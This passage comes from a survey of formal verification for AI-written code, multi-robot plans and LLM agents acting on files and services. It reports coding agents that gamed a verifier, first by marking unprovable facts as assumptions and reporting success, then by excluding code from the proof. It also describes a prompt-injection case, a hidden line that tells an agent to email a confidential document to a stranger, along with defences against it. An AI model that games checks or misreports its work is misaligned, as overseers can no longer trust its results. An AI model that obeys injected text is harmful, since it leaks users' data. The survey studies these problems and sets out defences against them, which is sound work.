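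Training raised the share of held-out tasks with verified code from 66.1% to 93.5% in Dafny and from 56.3% to 100% in Nagini. The Nagini proofs are about small Python models of changes to real projects. When the agent also had to write the real change, 72.5% of its patches passed the project's tests, so a complete proof about the model evidently doesn't guarantee a working patch.

### Security software with correct proofs and wrong keys

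*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language for high-reliability systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. The software is about 78,000 lines long and includes encryption routines, network protocols and a chat client. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, established all 49,280 proof obligations, the separate facts that make up the proofs. About 5,000 of these obligations belong to a module that people wrote.

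For the hash functions, the AES cipher and a few other parts, the proofs show that the code computes the right result. For the post-quantum encryption and most of the protocol code, they show only that the code won't overflow a number, access an array out of bounds or read uninitialised data. A basic separation-logic proof similarly doesn't show that the code computes the right result.

One defect was in the program's implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Both sides compute their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening handshake, which doesn't depend on that order. But the first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, did not decrypt correctly. A test between two copies of the agent's program would probably have missed the mistake, because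 both would have derived the same wrong keys.

Another defect was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder put two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest size. The proofs succeeded for every size, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest, but the tests for the larger sizes exposed the error. Contracts that stated the published standards precisely would have ruled out both defects.

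The agents also got around the verifier. Early on, an agent couldn't prove some facts about another encryption scheme, so it marked them as assumptions and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added an instruction against it. The agent then began to exclude code from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban that outright because some code, such as network socket handling, has to stay outside the proof.

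Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand. The estimate is based on a single comparison, in which FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision and a junior developer needed about six weeks for a similar implementation and proof.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even with the right contract, a proof is only as reliable as its trusted base, which includes the proof checker, and checkers have bugs. According to the July 2026 release notes of the proof assistant Lean (2026), a malicious program could make Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accept a proof of "false", from which anything follows. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, which made Lean accept a tiny fake proof of that theorem. Lean's developers have fixed both bugs.

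An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted could learn to exploit one. A second checker helps but isn't a complete defence. The July bug didn't affect nanoda, a separate checker, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Dafny, SPARK and the Rust verifier Verus depend on automatic solvers, which are much larger than Lean's kernel. These tools accept a proof obligation when a solver reports that no counterexample exists, but the solver gives no evidence to inspect. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports wrong answers of this kind from several solvers, including Z3, which Verus uses. In one case, Z3 declared that certain conditions could not be satisfied, although the set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies them.

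Philipp had agents extend Z3 to produce a certificate for each such answer and write verified programs to check the certificates. All 3,726 solver queries from 20 Verus projects passed. The bugs Philipp had found in Z3 didn't affect any of them.

Philipp then planted faults in the system. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary scripts around them missed several faults. A shell command could overwrite a protected contract. A false assumption could go undetected in a type of file that the scripts didn't scan. A rejected proof could produce the message "VERIFIED", because the code that printed the result was outside the proof. Philipp closed these gaps, but the scripts still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could disable them.

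A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. Philipp's SPARK programs depend on an unverified compiler. CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, can remove this assumption on the processors it supports. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a team that tried CompCert when it didn't yet support many of the processors their users needed.

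Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided having to trust the compiler by proving their theorem about the compiled xv6 kernel, which has 8,725 machine instructions. They still had to trust the official RISC-V model, in which they found a bug.

Verified code also runs alongside code that nobody has proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a buffer overflow that the author found while testing a verified version of the zlib compression library. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run.

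*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes differences between Rust programs and the translated versions that the verifier checks.

Verified code can have very few bugs. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* says that HACL*, a verified library with 135,000 lines of generated code, has had "several bugs" in nine years of use.

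### Does the contract match the request?

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, counts the theorem's statement as part of the trusted base, because a checker will accept a proof of an empty or mistaken statement. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that getting this statement right is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. If a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], they could want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. A model can write a precise contract and a correct proof for either result, but only the user knows which is right.

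Reading a contract isn't always enough to find its gaps. Lahiri describes a contract for a function that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but a function that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. An automated test with altered outputs found the gap.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write contracts from English descriptions. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and had agents write the preconditions and postconditions for Verus. They tested each contract on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Many of the tests came from inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs.

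Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the contracts right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but competition problems are far more precise than most requests for software.

Writing the program was often easier than specifying what it should do. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a working program for 153 of the 187 problems where it had written a wrong contract. When it judged its own contracts, it also accepted 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

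Another approach is to write down the intent twice and look for contradictions. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) had one agent turn a task's description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, while another translated the tests. Lean then checked whether any program could satisfy both. On real programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the best model detected 72.8% of the conflicts. The highest share with a formal proof was 51.1%, from a different model.

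Those proofs cover only the translated versions. People checked 60 of these versions by hand and found that 52 matched the original task and tests. The method also can't catch a mistake that the description and the tests share.

Some ambiguities need an answer from the user. TiCoder, an earlier system that Lahiri worked on, generates several programs and finds inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user an input with a possible output, which the user accepts or rejects. For append_value, one such question could be whether adding 3 to [1, 2] should give [1, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

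Once people have agreed on a contract, they also have to keep it from being weakened. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that when existing code violates a new specification, a team under pressure to release may loosen the specification until the proof passes. It recommends treating every specification change as security-relevant and reviewing it as closely as a code change.

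## How far does the method carry over to plans for robots?

A machine tool works in an enclosed space, and its program fixes every move in advance. Robots often share a floor with other robots and people, and have to measure where things are. The strongest work on applying a separating conjunction to robots is *Multiparty Motion Coordination* (Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey, 2020), published six years before Lee's proposal. It proved that programs for groups of robots avoid collisions, and some of those programs were run on real hardware.

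In their main example, a cart travels between a red robot arm and a green one. The cart tells both arms which one it will visit, drives there and signals its arrival. That arm picks an object off the cart while the other arm continues its own work.

### A contract for a movement

Each robot's program consists of messages and motion primitives, which are named movements such as "drive to the green arm". A precondition and a postcondition aren't enough for a movement, because two robots can start and finish in different places and still collide on the way. The contract for a motion primitive therefore adds:

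- **An assumption** about what the other robots do during the movement.
- **A guarantee** about the robot's own position and speed at every moment.
- **A footprint**, the space the robot may occupy, which can change with time.
- **A duration**, the period in which the robot is ready to exchange messages, and whether a message may interrupt the movement.

Suppose the cart starts at rest, accelerates at 1 m/s² to the midpoint of a 4 m trip, and then brakes at the same rate. The trip takes 4 seconds. The guarantee relates speed v to position x, with v² = 2x in the first half and v² = 2(4 − x) in the second.

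Two robots can move at the same time if each keeps its guarantee whenever the other does, and the two guarantees imply that the robots' footprints never overlap. The proof avoids circularity by working forwards through time. Each robot's behaviour up to a given moment depends only on the other's behaviour up to that moment, so neither can be the first to break its guarantee.

The arm's footprint has to change over time because the cart must drive into part of the half-sphere of space that the arm normally uses around its base. The contract lets the arm use the whole half-sphere while the cart is far away, but makes it rise as the cart approaches. To allow this, the cart sends its position, its target and a lower bound on its travel time. The arm's contract treats the cart as if it advanced steadily and arrived exactly at that bound, so if the cart is late, the arm is already out of the way.

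The bound has to be chosen carefully. For the 4 m trip, 4 seconds is too long. Steady progress would put the cart at 3 m after 3 seconds, but it is actually at 3.5 m, outside its stated footprint, so the proof would fail. A bound of 3.4 seconds works.

### A star between groups of robots

In this system the separating conjunction joins two parts of a robot protocol instead of two claims about a heap. G₁ * G₂ means that the two parts run side by side under these conditions:

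- No robot takes part in both.
- No messages pass between them.
- The motion of one group doesn't physically affect the other, as a cart affects an arm mounted on it.
- At every moment, each group stays in its own region of space.

This is close to the parallel rule of concurrent separation logic. While the cart and the green arm exchange messages, the red arm can work without receiving any of them. Without the star, every robot would have to change movements at the same time, so each message between the cart and the green arm would require another message to the red arm.

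The star also removes the need to compare every pair of robots, much as it did for Reynolds's lists. If a person divides the floor into one lane per cart, the verifier only has to show that the lanes don't overlap and that each cart stays in its own.

The main theorem guarantees that the robots never collide if they start apart and each program follows its part of the protocol. It also guarantees that the system can always take another step, which rules out the deadlocks that an ordinary triple allows. It doesn't guarantee that the robots finish their task, and it depends on the contracts being true of the real machines.

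### Four tasks and a sorting line

Majumdar and colleagues compared their verifier with an earlier one that had no separating conjunction. The times below are for checking that the movements are compatible, which made up almost all of the work.

| Task | What the robots do | Earlier system | With the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | An arm mounted on a cart picks up an object | Over 3,600 s | 7 s |
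| Handover | The arm takes an object from a second cart | 2,224 s | 70 s |
| Twist and turn | The arm takes an object, then the arm and both carts move at once | 599 s | 203 s |
| Underpass | An arm holds a cart's load while the cart passes under an obstacle | 187 s | 114 s |

The Fetch result makes the gain look larger than it is. Two of the earlier system's 217 queries ran for an hour without an answer, possibly because of a solver bug, and the other 215 took 134 seconds in total.

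In a separate test, carts drove back and forth in parallel lanes. With the separating conjunction (the star), checking time grew in proportion to the number of carts, while the earlier system soon reached the 200-second limit. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that larger examples time out without the star. They are probably right, but the earlier system also made all the robots move in fixed, synchronised steps, so these tests don't isolate the star's effect.

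The largest example was a sorting job with two arms, a cart, a colour sensor and a machine that supplies parts. Checking the movements took 2,410 seconds, or about 40 minutes. Majumdar and colleagues didn't try this example on the earlier system, which they expected to fail.

People wrote all of these programs, and the contracts took much more writing than the code. The sorting programs have about 130 lines, while the motion specifications have about 1,160. A language model could perhaps write just the new programs, which are the short part, using movements that people had already specified. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test this.

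With the real robots, a person stood in for the colour sensor and the parts machine. The proof also assumed positions that the cart couldn't maintain by itself. The cart estimated its position from its wheel movements, so its error grew as it drove, and someone had to reset its position by hand on every round.

### Two arms and one bin

Lee's parallel rule rejects two tools that use the same cell, even if they use it an hour apart. Including time in the address fixes this by making each location a cell paired with a one-second interval. Interval 0 runs from time 0 up to, but not including, time 1.

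Suppose arm A uses a bin from time 0 to time 4 and arm B uses it from 4 to 8, including the time they need to enter and leave. The claims on the bin are:

> R(bin × {0, 1, 2, 3}, Arm A) * R(bin × {4, 5, 6, 7}, Arm B)

The two sets share no location, so the formula can be true and the plan passes.

Suppose arm A runs one second late. It is still in the bin during second 4, when arm B enters, and they may collide. The proof was correct but covered only arms that keep to the schedule. In software, ownership passes when a program does something, such as putting an address into a buffer, but in this plan it passes when the clock reaches 4, whether or not arm A has left.

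A guard interval is extra time added to a plan to absorb delays. If the proof assigns the bin to arm A for seconds 0 to 5 and arm B waits until time 6, arm A can be up to two seconds late, but the job takes 10 seconds instead of 8. Planners for fleets of robots use the same idea. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) describes "k-robust" plans, which stay safe with up to k delays.

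A lock makes arm B wait for a signal that arm A has left, however long that takes. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a controller of this kind, which lets a robot start moving into a shared place only after the robot scheduled before it has finished moving out. If the original plan has no conflicts, it stays safe under any finite delay.

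| Arm A leaves the bin | Schedule only | Two-second guard | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, at 4 | B enters at 4 | B enters at 6 | B enters at 4 |
| One second late | Possible collision | B enters at 6 | B enters at 5 |
| Three seconds late | Possible collision | Possible collision | B enters at 7 |
| Never | Possible collision | Possible collision | B waits forever |

With a lock, the formula no longer has to mention time. The bin's cells belong to the lock until an arm takes them, as in Lee's hand-off zones for machine tools. The proof then depends on the signal that arm A has left the bin. If arm A jams halfway out and its controller still sends the signal when the "leave" command ends, arm B will enter the bin while arm A is in it. The signal should therefore come from a measurement of the arm's position.

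### Motion between the listed positions

Describing a robot's motion in cells and seconds is safe only if each claim covers every cell the robot passes through, not just its sampled positions. Separation logic can express ownership of all those cells, but identifying them requires a model of how the robot moves, which the logic doesn't provide.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach, given limits on the errors in its starting position and its response to commands. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, used it to check driving commands from GPT-4o. The model received the robot's position, its distance readings and the goal, and proposed speeds and turning rates for the next few steps. The safety software then did the following:

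1. It computed the reachable set for each step, using 600 steps of recorded driving to estimate how the robot responds.
2. It checked whether any of these sets overlapped an obstacle.
3. If one did, it adjusted the commands and checked again.
4. If it couldn't find a safe adjustment in time, it went back to the previous safe plan, which ended with the robot stopped.

The overlap test serves the same purpose as Lee's, but uses sets derived from the robot's recorded behaviour. The analysis took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and steps. A wheeled robot in two simulated environments and a small car in a laboratory reached their targets without hitting anything.

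The guarantee covers any command the model might give. It assumes that obstacles stay still, the robot senses all of them at once, the noise has a known limit, and the recorded data are rich enough to bound the robot's behaviour. The method could be combined with Majumdar and colleagues' contracts by using a reachable set as a footprint.

Reachability analysis of this kind covers only a few steps ahead. A hybrid-systems proof can cover unlimited time and leave quantities such as speed and weight as variables. It models the robot as a program that alternates between control decisions and physical motion described by differential equations. For a robot that is moving at speed v toward a wall at distance d and can brake at rate b, a useful invariant is v² ≤ 2bd. During braking, both sides fall at the same rate, so the inequality stays true until the robot stops. With b = 2 m/s² and d = 1 m,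 the robot may travel at up to 2 m/s. The same proof covers every other braking rate and distance.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a self-driving vehicle as one control step followed by a period of motion, repeated any number of times. It adds monitoring while the controller runs, because a proof about the model doesn't apply to a vehicle that behaves differently from it.

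These proofs used to need an expert, but language models can now write some of them. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X, a prover for hybrid systems. GPT-5 proved all five test problems within a limit of eight runs and $24 of model calls, while the prover's own automation solved none of them. One problem, about a reactor's cooling system, had taken a human expert three days. The five problems included a train controller but no robot plan.

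### Positions that come from sensors

After a program writes 5 to a memory cell, we can prove that the cell holds 5, but a robot has only a measurement of where a box is. Ownership still works if the measurement error has a firm limit. When a camera places a box at 2 m with an error of at most 5 cm, the proof can include ownership of every location the box might occupy. Majumdar and colleagues represent such limits by treating the environment as an extra participant whose contract might, for example, keep a disturbance between −1 and 1.

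Many sensors have no firm limit on their error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a margin of 6 cm covers 99.7% of readings. At ten independent readings a second, one still falls outside the margin about every 37 seconds. A larger margin makes this rarer but never impossible, so a proof can only limit the probability of a collision. That requires a probabilistic logic or planner. Majumdar and colleagues leave the probabilistic version of their theory to future work.

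A sensor can also miss an object altogether, which has the same effect as a clamp missing from a CAD map. In both cases, unseen space should count as blocked. Hafez and colleagues note that a robot with limited sensing can still be safe if it detects obstacles from far enough away to stop. That distance depends on its top speed and its brakes. This works for obstacles that start out beyond the sensor's range, but not for a glass door that the sensor never detects.

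### People who follow no contract

The frame rule is reasonable for memory, where a proof can include every program with access to it. In a kitchen, someone may move a chair into the robot's path while the robot is doing something else, and writing in the plan that the robot owns that path doesn't keep anyone out of it.

A fence with a locked gate gives a robot exclusive ownership of its space by physically keeping people out, as long as the gate works. Where people and robots share a space, the proof has to rely on a weaker assumption about people, such as a maximum walking speed. Majumdar and colleagues say their contracts can include such limits on moving obstacles.

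Suppose a person moves at up to 2 m/s, and the robot travels at 1 m/s and takes half a second to stop. While it brakes, the robot covers 25 cm and the person can cover 1 m. The robot must therefore start braking when they are at least 1.25 m apart, with more room for any delay in sensing. This guarantees that the robot is stationary before they meet, although the person can still walk into it.

Reachability analysis can compute the growing region where a person might be, but Hafez and colleagues' theorem covers only obstacles that stay still. Hybrid games, which Kabra and colleagues' system handles, go further by treating the controller as one player and giving it an opponent that makes the worst possible choices within stated limits. A proof shows that the controller can stay safe whatever the opponent does. The guarantee no longer applies if a real person runs faster than the model allows.

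### Tasks where contact is the aim

A collision check works against a robot that is supposed to pick up a cup. The gripper has to touch the cup, so on a grid their cells may overlap, and with padding they almost certainly will. Here the cup needs to change owners instead of staying separate. A contract for the grasp could be:

> {hand ↦ empty * cup ↦ on table} grasp {hand ↦ holding cup}

After the grasp, the cup's cells become part of the arm's footprint and move with it. A later move fails if the cup would hit a shelf, even if the arm itself would clear it. Putting the cup down returns those cells to the table.

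Fractional permissions can describe two arms passing the cup between them. While both hold it, each has half of the claim. If moving the cup requires the whole claim, neither arm may pull it away until the other lets go. The halves don't help two arms carrying a table together, because both arms have to move at once. A joint contract for the pair would be better, since their motions affect each other. Majumdar and colleagues' system supports only some joint movements, because it allows at most one uninterruptible movement at a time within a group.

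Ownership doesn't describe force. If two fingers squeeze a 300 g cup from opposite sides and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons to hold the cup up. The cells are the same whether each finger presses with 1 newton, when the cup slips, or 100, when it may break. A hybrid-systems proof that ruled out both outcomes would need equations for contact and friction, and it would hold only for the range of weights and surfaces it assumed.

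Many task specifications do not track whether the robot keeps hold of an object. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that has to fetch a blue ball and release it by a potted conifer. The task formula requires the robot to eventually be near the ball, then pick it up, then be near the conifer, then release the ball. "Pick" is a single true-or-false statement, although the recorded action lasted 323 frames. A plan can satisfy the formula even if the ball slips out of the gripper.

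### Checks on plans written by language models

Researchers already check model-written robot plans with formal methods, but mostly with temporal logic, which describes the order of events. An early example is *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), in which GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for turning right at a junction. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a simplified program, found that only one of them broke a safety rule.

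Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, used such failures to improve later plans. GPT-5-nano wrote reusable descriptions of skills, such as driving round an obstacle, and GPT-4o-mini used them to write plans for a ground robot and a drone. One rule was:

> G(people_observed → X stop)

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so the robot must stop in the step after it sees a person. When a plan broke a rule, the system sent the violation to GPT-5-nano, which revised the skill.

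The system also checked that each skill's own rule was consistent with the general safety rules, which guards against the same problem as a false precondition. At first 89% of the skills passed, and 97% passed after one round of feedback.

The tests covered 400 plans and 11 rules. Plans from the improved skills satisfied 97.2% of the rules on average, but the share of plans that broke at least one rule could be higher than 2.8%. If five rules applied to each plan, that share would be between 2.8% and 14%.

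The proofs also depend on unverified code, written by a language model, that determines when statements such as "people_observed" are true. If this code wrongly evaluates "people_observed" as false, a plan can satisfy the rule while the robot drives towards a person. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can invalidate the guarantee.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that screens the user's command before any plan exists. If the command passes, SafeGate writes a contract with conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. It then steps through the plan, tracking where things are, what the robot is holding and how close people are. The solver Z3 checks the conditions at each step.

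On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate accepted 77 of the 83 safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones; the rest were ambiguous. These figures measure only how well it screens commands. SafeGate also blocked every task in 30 simulated scenarios, but all the tasks were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. Obi and colleagues tested the plan check on a real robot but describe the results only in words, so the evidence for that check is weak.

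Results in this field depend heavily on which hazards the rules anticipate. RoboGuard, another system, turns safety rules into temporal logic and corrects plans that break them. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that were executed from over 92% to below 3% when attackers tried to trick the model. In Obi and colleagues' benchmark, it accepted 39 of the 100 unsafe commands. Many of the hazards it missed in their simulations came from missing information, such as what was in a bottle, or from the state of the room after the robot had acted.

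None of these systems uses separation logic. For a single robot, this may matter little, because a rule such as "stop when you see a person" is about the order of events, and the separating conjunction adds nothing to it. The conjunction becomes useful when several robots share space. Yang and colleagues' proofs cover only skills that run one after another. *EvoPlan* (2026), which checks plans for a single ground robot, says that a version for several robots would need added constraints on shared resources. Majumdar and colleagues' separating conjunction could supply some of those constraints, with temporal logic still governing what each robot does within its own region.

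## How far does it carry over to agents that act on files, accounts and services?

A language-model agent that tidies a disk or books a hotel does so by calling tools that run shell commands, edit files, change database rows or send requests to web services. These actions don't involve weight, force or sensor noise, so they avoid much of what makes robots difficult. But we have to decide what counts as a location before we can write P * Q about them.

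| The agent acts on | A location could be | Where the comparison with memory breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A name in a directory, or the stored file behind it | One file can have several names |
| A web page | An element of the page | Clicking a button can change a server elsewhere |
| A database | A row with a given key | "Delete all orders over a year old" doesn't list its rows |
| A web service | A booking or an account | The provider decides what else a request does |

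Separation logics already exist for file systems and web pages. Browsers store a web page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model. *Local Reasoning about POSIX File Systems* (Gardner, Ntzik and Wright, 2014) explains that scripts reach the nodes of this tree directly through identifiers. An identifier works much like a memory address, because it stays with its node when a script moves the node. But a proof about the tree covers only the browser's copy of the page, so if an agent clicks "Buy", the proof doesn't cover the resulting change in the shop's database.

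### Why a path is not an address

POSIX is the standard that defines how Linux and similar systems handle files. A program refers to a file by a path such as /opt/widget/data, but Gardner and colleagues show that paths work badly as addresses. If a program renames /opt/widget to /opt/gadget, the path of every file below it changes too, whereas writing to a memory cell never changes the addresses of other cells.

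Their logic keeps the directory tree as one structure and lets a proof cut out a branch. The branch gets a temporary address, x, and a "path promise" that records where it belongs. If we write x@/opt for a branch that belongs at /opt, the contract for deleting an empty directory is:

> {x@/opt ↦ widget[∅]} rmdir /opt/widget {x@/opt ↦ ∅}

The sign ∅ means "no entries", and the rest of the tree is the frame. A program must own everything below a directory to rename it, so no program can rename /opt while the branch is cut out.

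A file's contents have their own location, identified by a number called the inode. A directory entry links a name to an inode, and two names can link to the same one. Gardner and colleagues used claims about directory entries and inodes to specify a software installer that either installs the program or leaves the disk unchanged.

This logic covers only paths that go straight down the tree. Real paths can also contain "..", which goes up one level, and symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path. Ntzik and Gardner, in *Reasoning about the POSIX File System* (2015), found that path promises don't work for such paths, because a command can break the path it follows. They introduced fusion logic, which handles both ".." and symbolic links.

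One of Ntzik and Gardner's examples deletes /usr/lib/tex/../tex. The path enters tex, goes back up and then names tex as the directory to delete. The command needs the whole claim on tex to delete it, plus another claim to pass through it. Fractional permissions can't provide both, because the fractions can't add up to more than 1. Ntzik and Gardner therefore add a permission of 0, which lets a path pass through a directory that someone else may delete.

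Once tex is gone, any claim whose path passes through it is out of date, even if the claim is about a different directory. The ordinary frame rule would preserve that claim, so they replace the rule:

> From {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q ∗̂ R}.

The sign ∗̂ means that the proof must correct R for the effects of C before it continues. In a file system, a command can affect state it never touches.

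The logic exposed a fault in `rm -r`, the standard command for deleting a directory and its contents. If the path passes through a subdirectory and comes back up, the command deletes that subdirectory and breaks its own path. Ntzik and Gardner found such problems in three widely used versions. In their test, the GNU and FreeBSD versions emptied the directory but left it in place. Converting the path to a direct one before deletion fixed the third version, from BusyBox.

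### A link that leads out of the directory

Suppose an agent is allowed to delete files only under /work, which contains a symbolic link, /work/cache, to /home/ana/photos. The agent runs `rm /work/cache/old.jpg`.

A check on the command's text passes because the path begins with /work, even though the command deletes one of Ana's photos. In the file-system logic, deleting the photo requires a claim on the entry old.jpg in the directory photos. The proof fails because the agent's claims cover /work and the link itself, but not the directory the link leads to.

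In *Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) made an early attempt to prove that model-written code accesses files safely. They attached preconditions to the file functions in Dafny, and GPT-4 had to write code that provably satisfied them. The test task was to add a file name to the path /home/user/documents/. GPT-4's ordinary Python version accepted names like ../../etc/passwd, which lead out of the directory. The Dafny version excluded such names in its own precondition, and the verifier accepted it on the first attempt. Kamran and colleagues also checked that the precondition wasn't contradictory.

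They tried only that one task, and the proof covers only the characters in the path. If a file called "notes" in the documents directory is a symbolic link, its path satisfies the precondition even if the link points to a file outside that directory.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a run-time check that follows links. The software around the agent holds a set of capabilities, each permitting one kind of effect under a stated condition. Before a read or write, it resolves any ".." and symbolic links in the path, then checks whether the result is inside the permitted directory. Here the result would be /home/ana/photos/old.jpg, which is outside /work. For shell commands, the software instead parses the command and decides whether to allow it. To stop this `rm`, it would also have to resolve the paths inside the command.

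Resolving paths doesn't help with hard links, which are two ordinary names for one inode. If /work/notes.txt and /home/ana/notes.txt are hard links to the same file, deleting the first is harmless because the second remains. Overwriting the first changes Ana's file, even though the path is inside /work. The logic distinguishes the two cases because deleting requires a claim on the name, while overwriting requires a claim on the inode.

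Timing causes another problem. A later specification from Gardner's group at Imperial College London (2018) describes a typical file operation as several separate reads followed by an update, and other programs can act between those steps. Another program could replace an ordinary directory with a link after the check has resolved the path but before the deletion. The operating system therefore has to enforce the limit at the moment of deletion, for instance by running the agent in a sandbox that doesn't contain Ana's files.

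Conditions on file actions can also be incomplete. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) used Lean to check a precondition and a postcondition for each action in a test file system. The check blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden text patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. The remaining third got through because the conditions lacked the necessary clauses.

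### Two agents, two files

Suppose agent A changes the function total() in prices.py to return pence instead of pounds. At the same time, agent B writes invoice.py, which calls total() and prints the result as pounds. An order worth £25 now produces an invoice for £2,500.

The footprints are disjoint, and the parallel rule gives a true conclusion:

> {prices.py ↦ p * invoice.py ↦ i} A ∥ B {prices.py ↦ p′ * invoice.py ↦ i′}

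This proof shows that neither agent overwrote the other's work, but it can't show that the program works because it represents the files' contents only as text.

The proof can catch the fault only if it specifies what total() returns, including the unit. Fractional permissions could then protect that contract. Agent B would hold half the permission while it relies on the contract, and agent A would need the full permission to change the contract. Agent A would have to wait or ask B to update the invoice code.

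*VERDICT* (2026) organises agents that verify C programs in a similar way. Each agent is the only owner of one function and publishes that function's contract. Publishing it alerts the agents that own the function's callers, and they can ask for a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's xv6 project, the proofs of each function's callers gave the proof agents comparable protection.

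Most repositories have no such contracts. Tests would catch this fault if they ran the invoice code with the real total(), but not if they replaced total() with a stand-in.

### A private document from the right account

A user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract and email the summary to a colleague. The document contains a hidden line that tells the agent to send the full text to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The agent has permission to read the document and to send email from the user's account, so a contract for the harmful action could be:

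> {doc ↦ text * account ↦ open} send(doc, stranger) {doc ↦ text * account ↦ open}

The agent owns everything it uses, and the document and account are unchanged afterwards, but the stranger now has the text. As with the earlier PIN example, these claims don't express secrecy.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a check on where the details of an action came from. Policy writers mark the user's instruction as trusted and retrieved text as untrusted. A payment the user requested can go through, but not one whose recipient came from a document. Such a rule would also block "pay the supplier named in this invoice" unless the supplier's name came from a field marked as trusted. It can't help if the user names the wrong person.

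In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a compiler to stop an agent from leaking secrets. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. The right to use a file or the network is a value in the program, and each function's type lists the rights the function can use, much like a footprint in separation logic.

Secret text arrives in a wrapper called Classified. Code can transform the text only with functions that have no access rights. A function that writes to file f lists f among its access rights, so the compiler rejects any attempt to apply it to the secret. A trusted model on the user's own computer can summarise the text inside the wrapper. The user sees the result, but the cloud model that runs the agent sees only a row of asterisks.

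Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of keys and confidential documents. They ran each of two models through 120 trials with injected instructions and 11 in which the user tried to extract secrets.

| Model | Trials with a leak, no wrapper | Trials with a leak, wrapper | Ordinary tasks completed with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 131 | 0 of 131 | 99.2% |
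| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 of 131 | 0 of 131 | 90.0% |

The restrictions have little effect on performance in ordinary work. On a benchmark of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% when it had to write typed Scala and 43.3% with its usual tools. In simulated customer service, it did slightly better with Scala than with its usual tools.

The guarantee doesn't cover leaks through a program's running time or external commands, which the compiler can't inspect. Someone also has to mark the secret files in advance. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same Scala feature to ensure that an agent can call a tool only in the part of the program where it has permission.

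### Effects that nobody can take back

A verifier normally checks a whole program before it runs. An agent often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so there is no complete program to check. Several systems from 2026 instead use transactions, a database technique that groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Their system, Atomix, makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until the whole transaction succeeds. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

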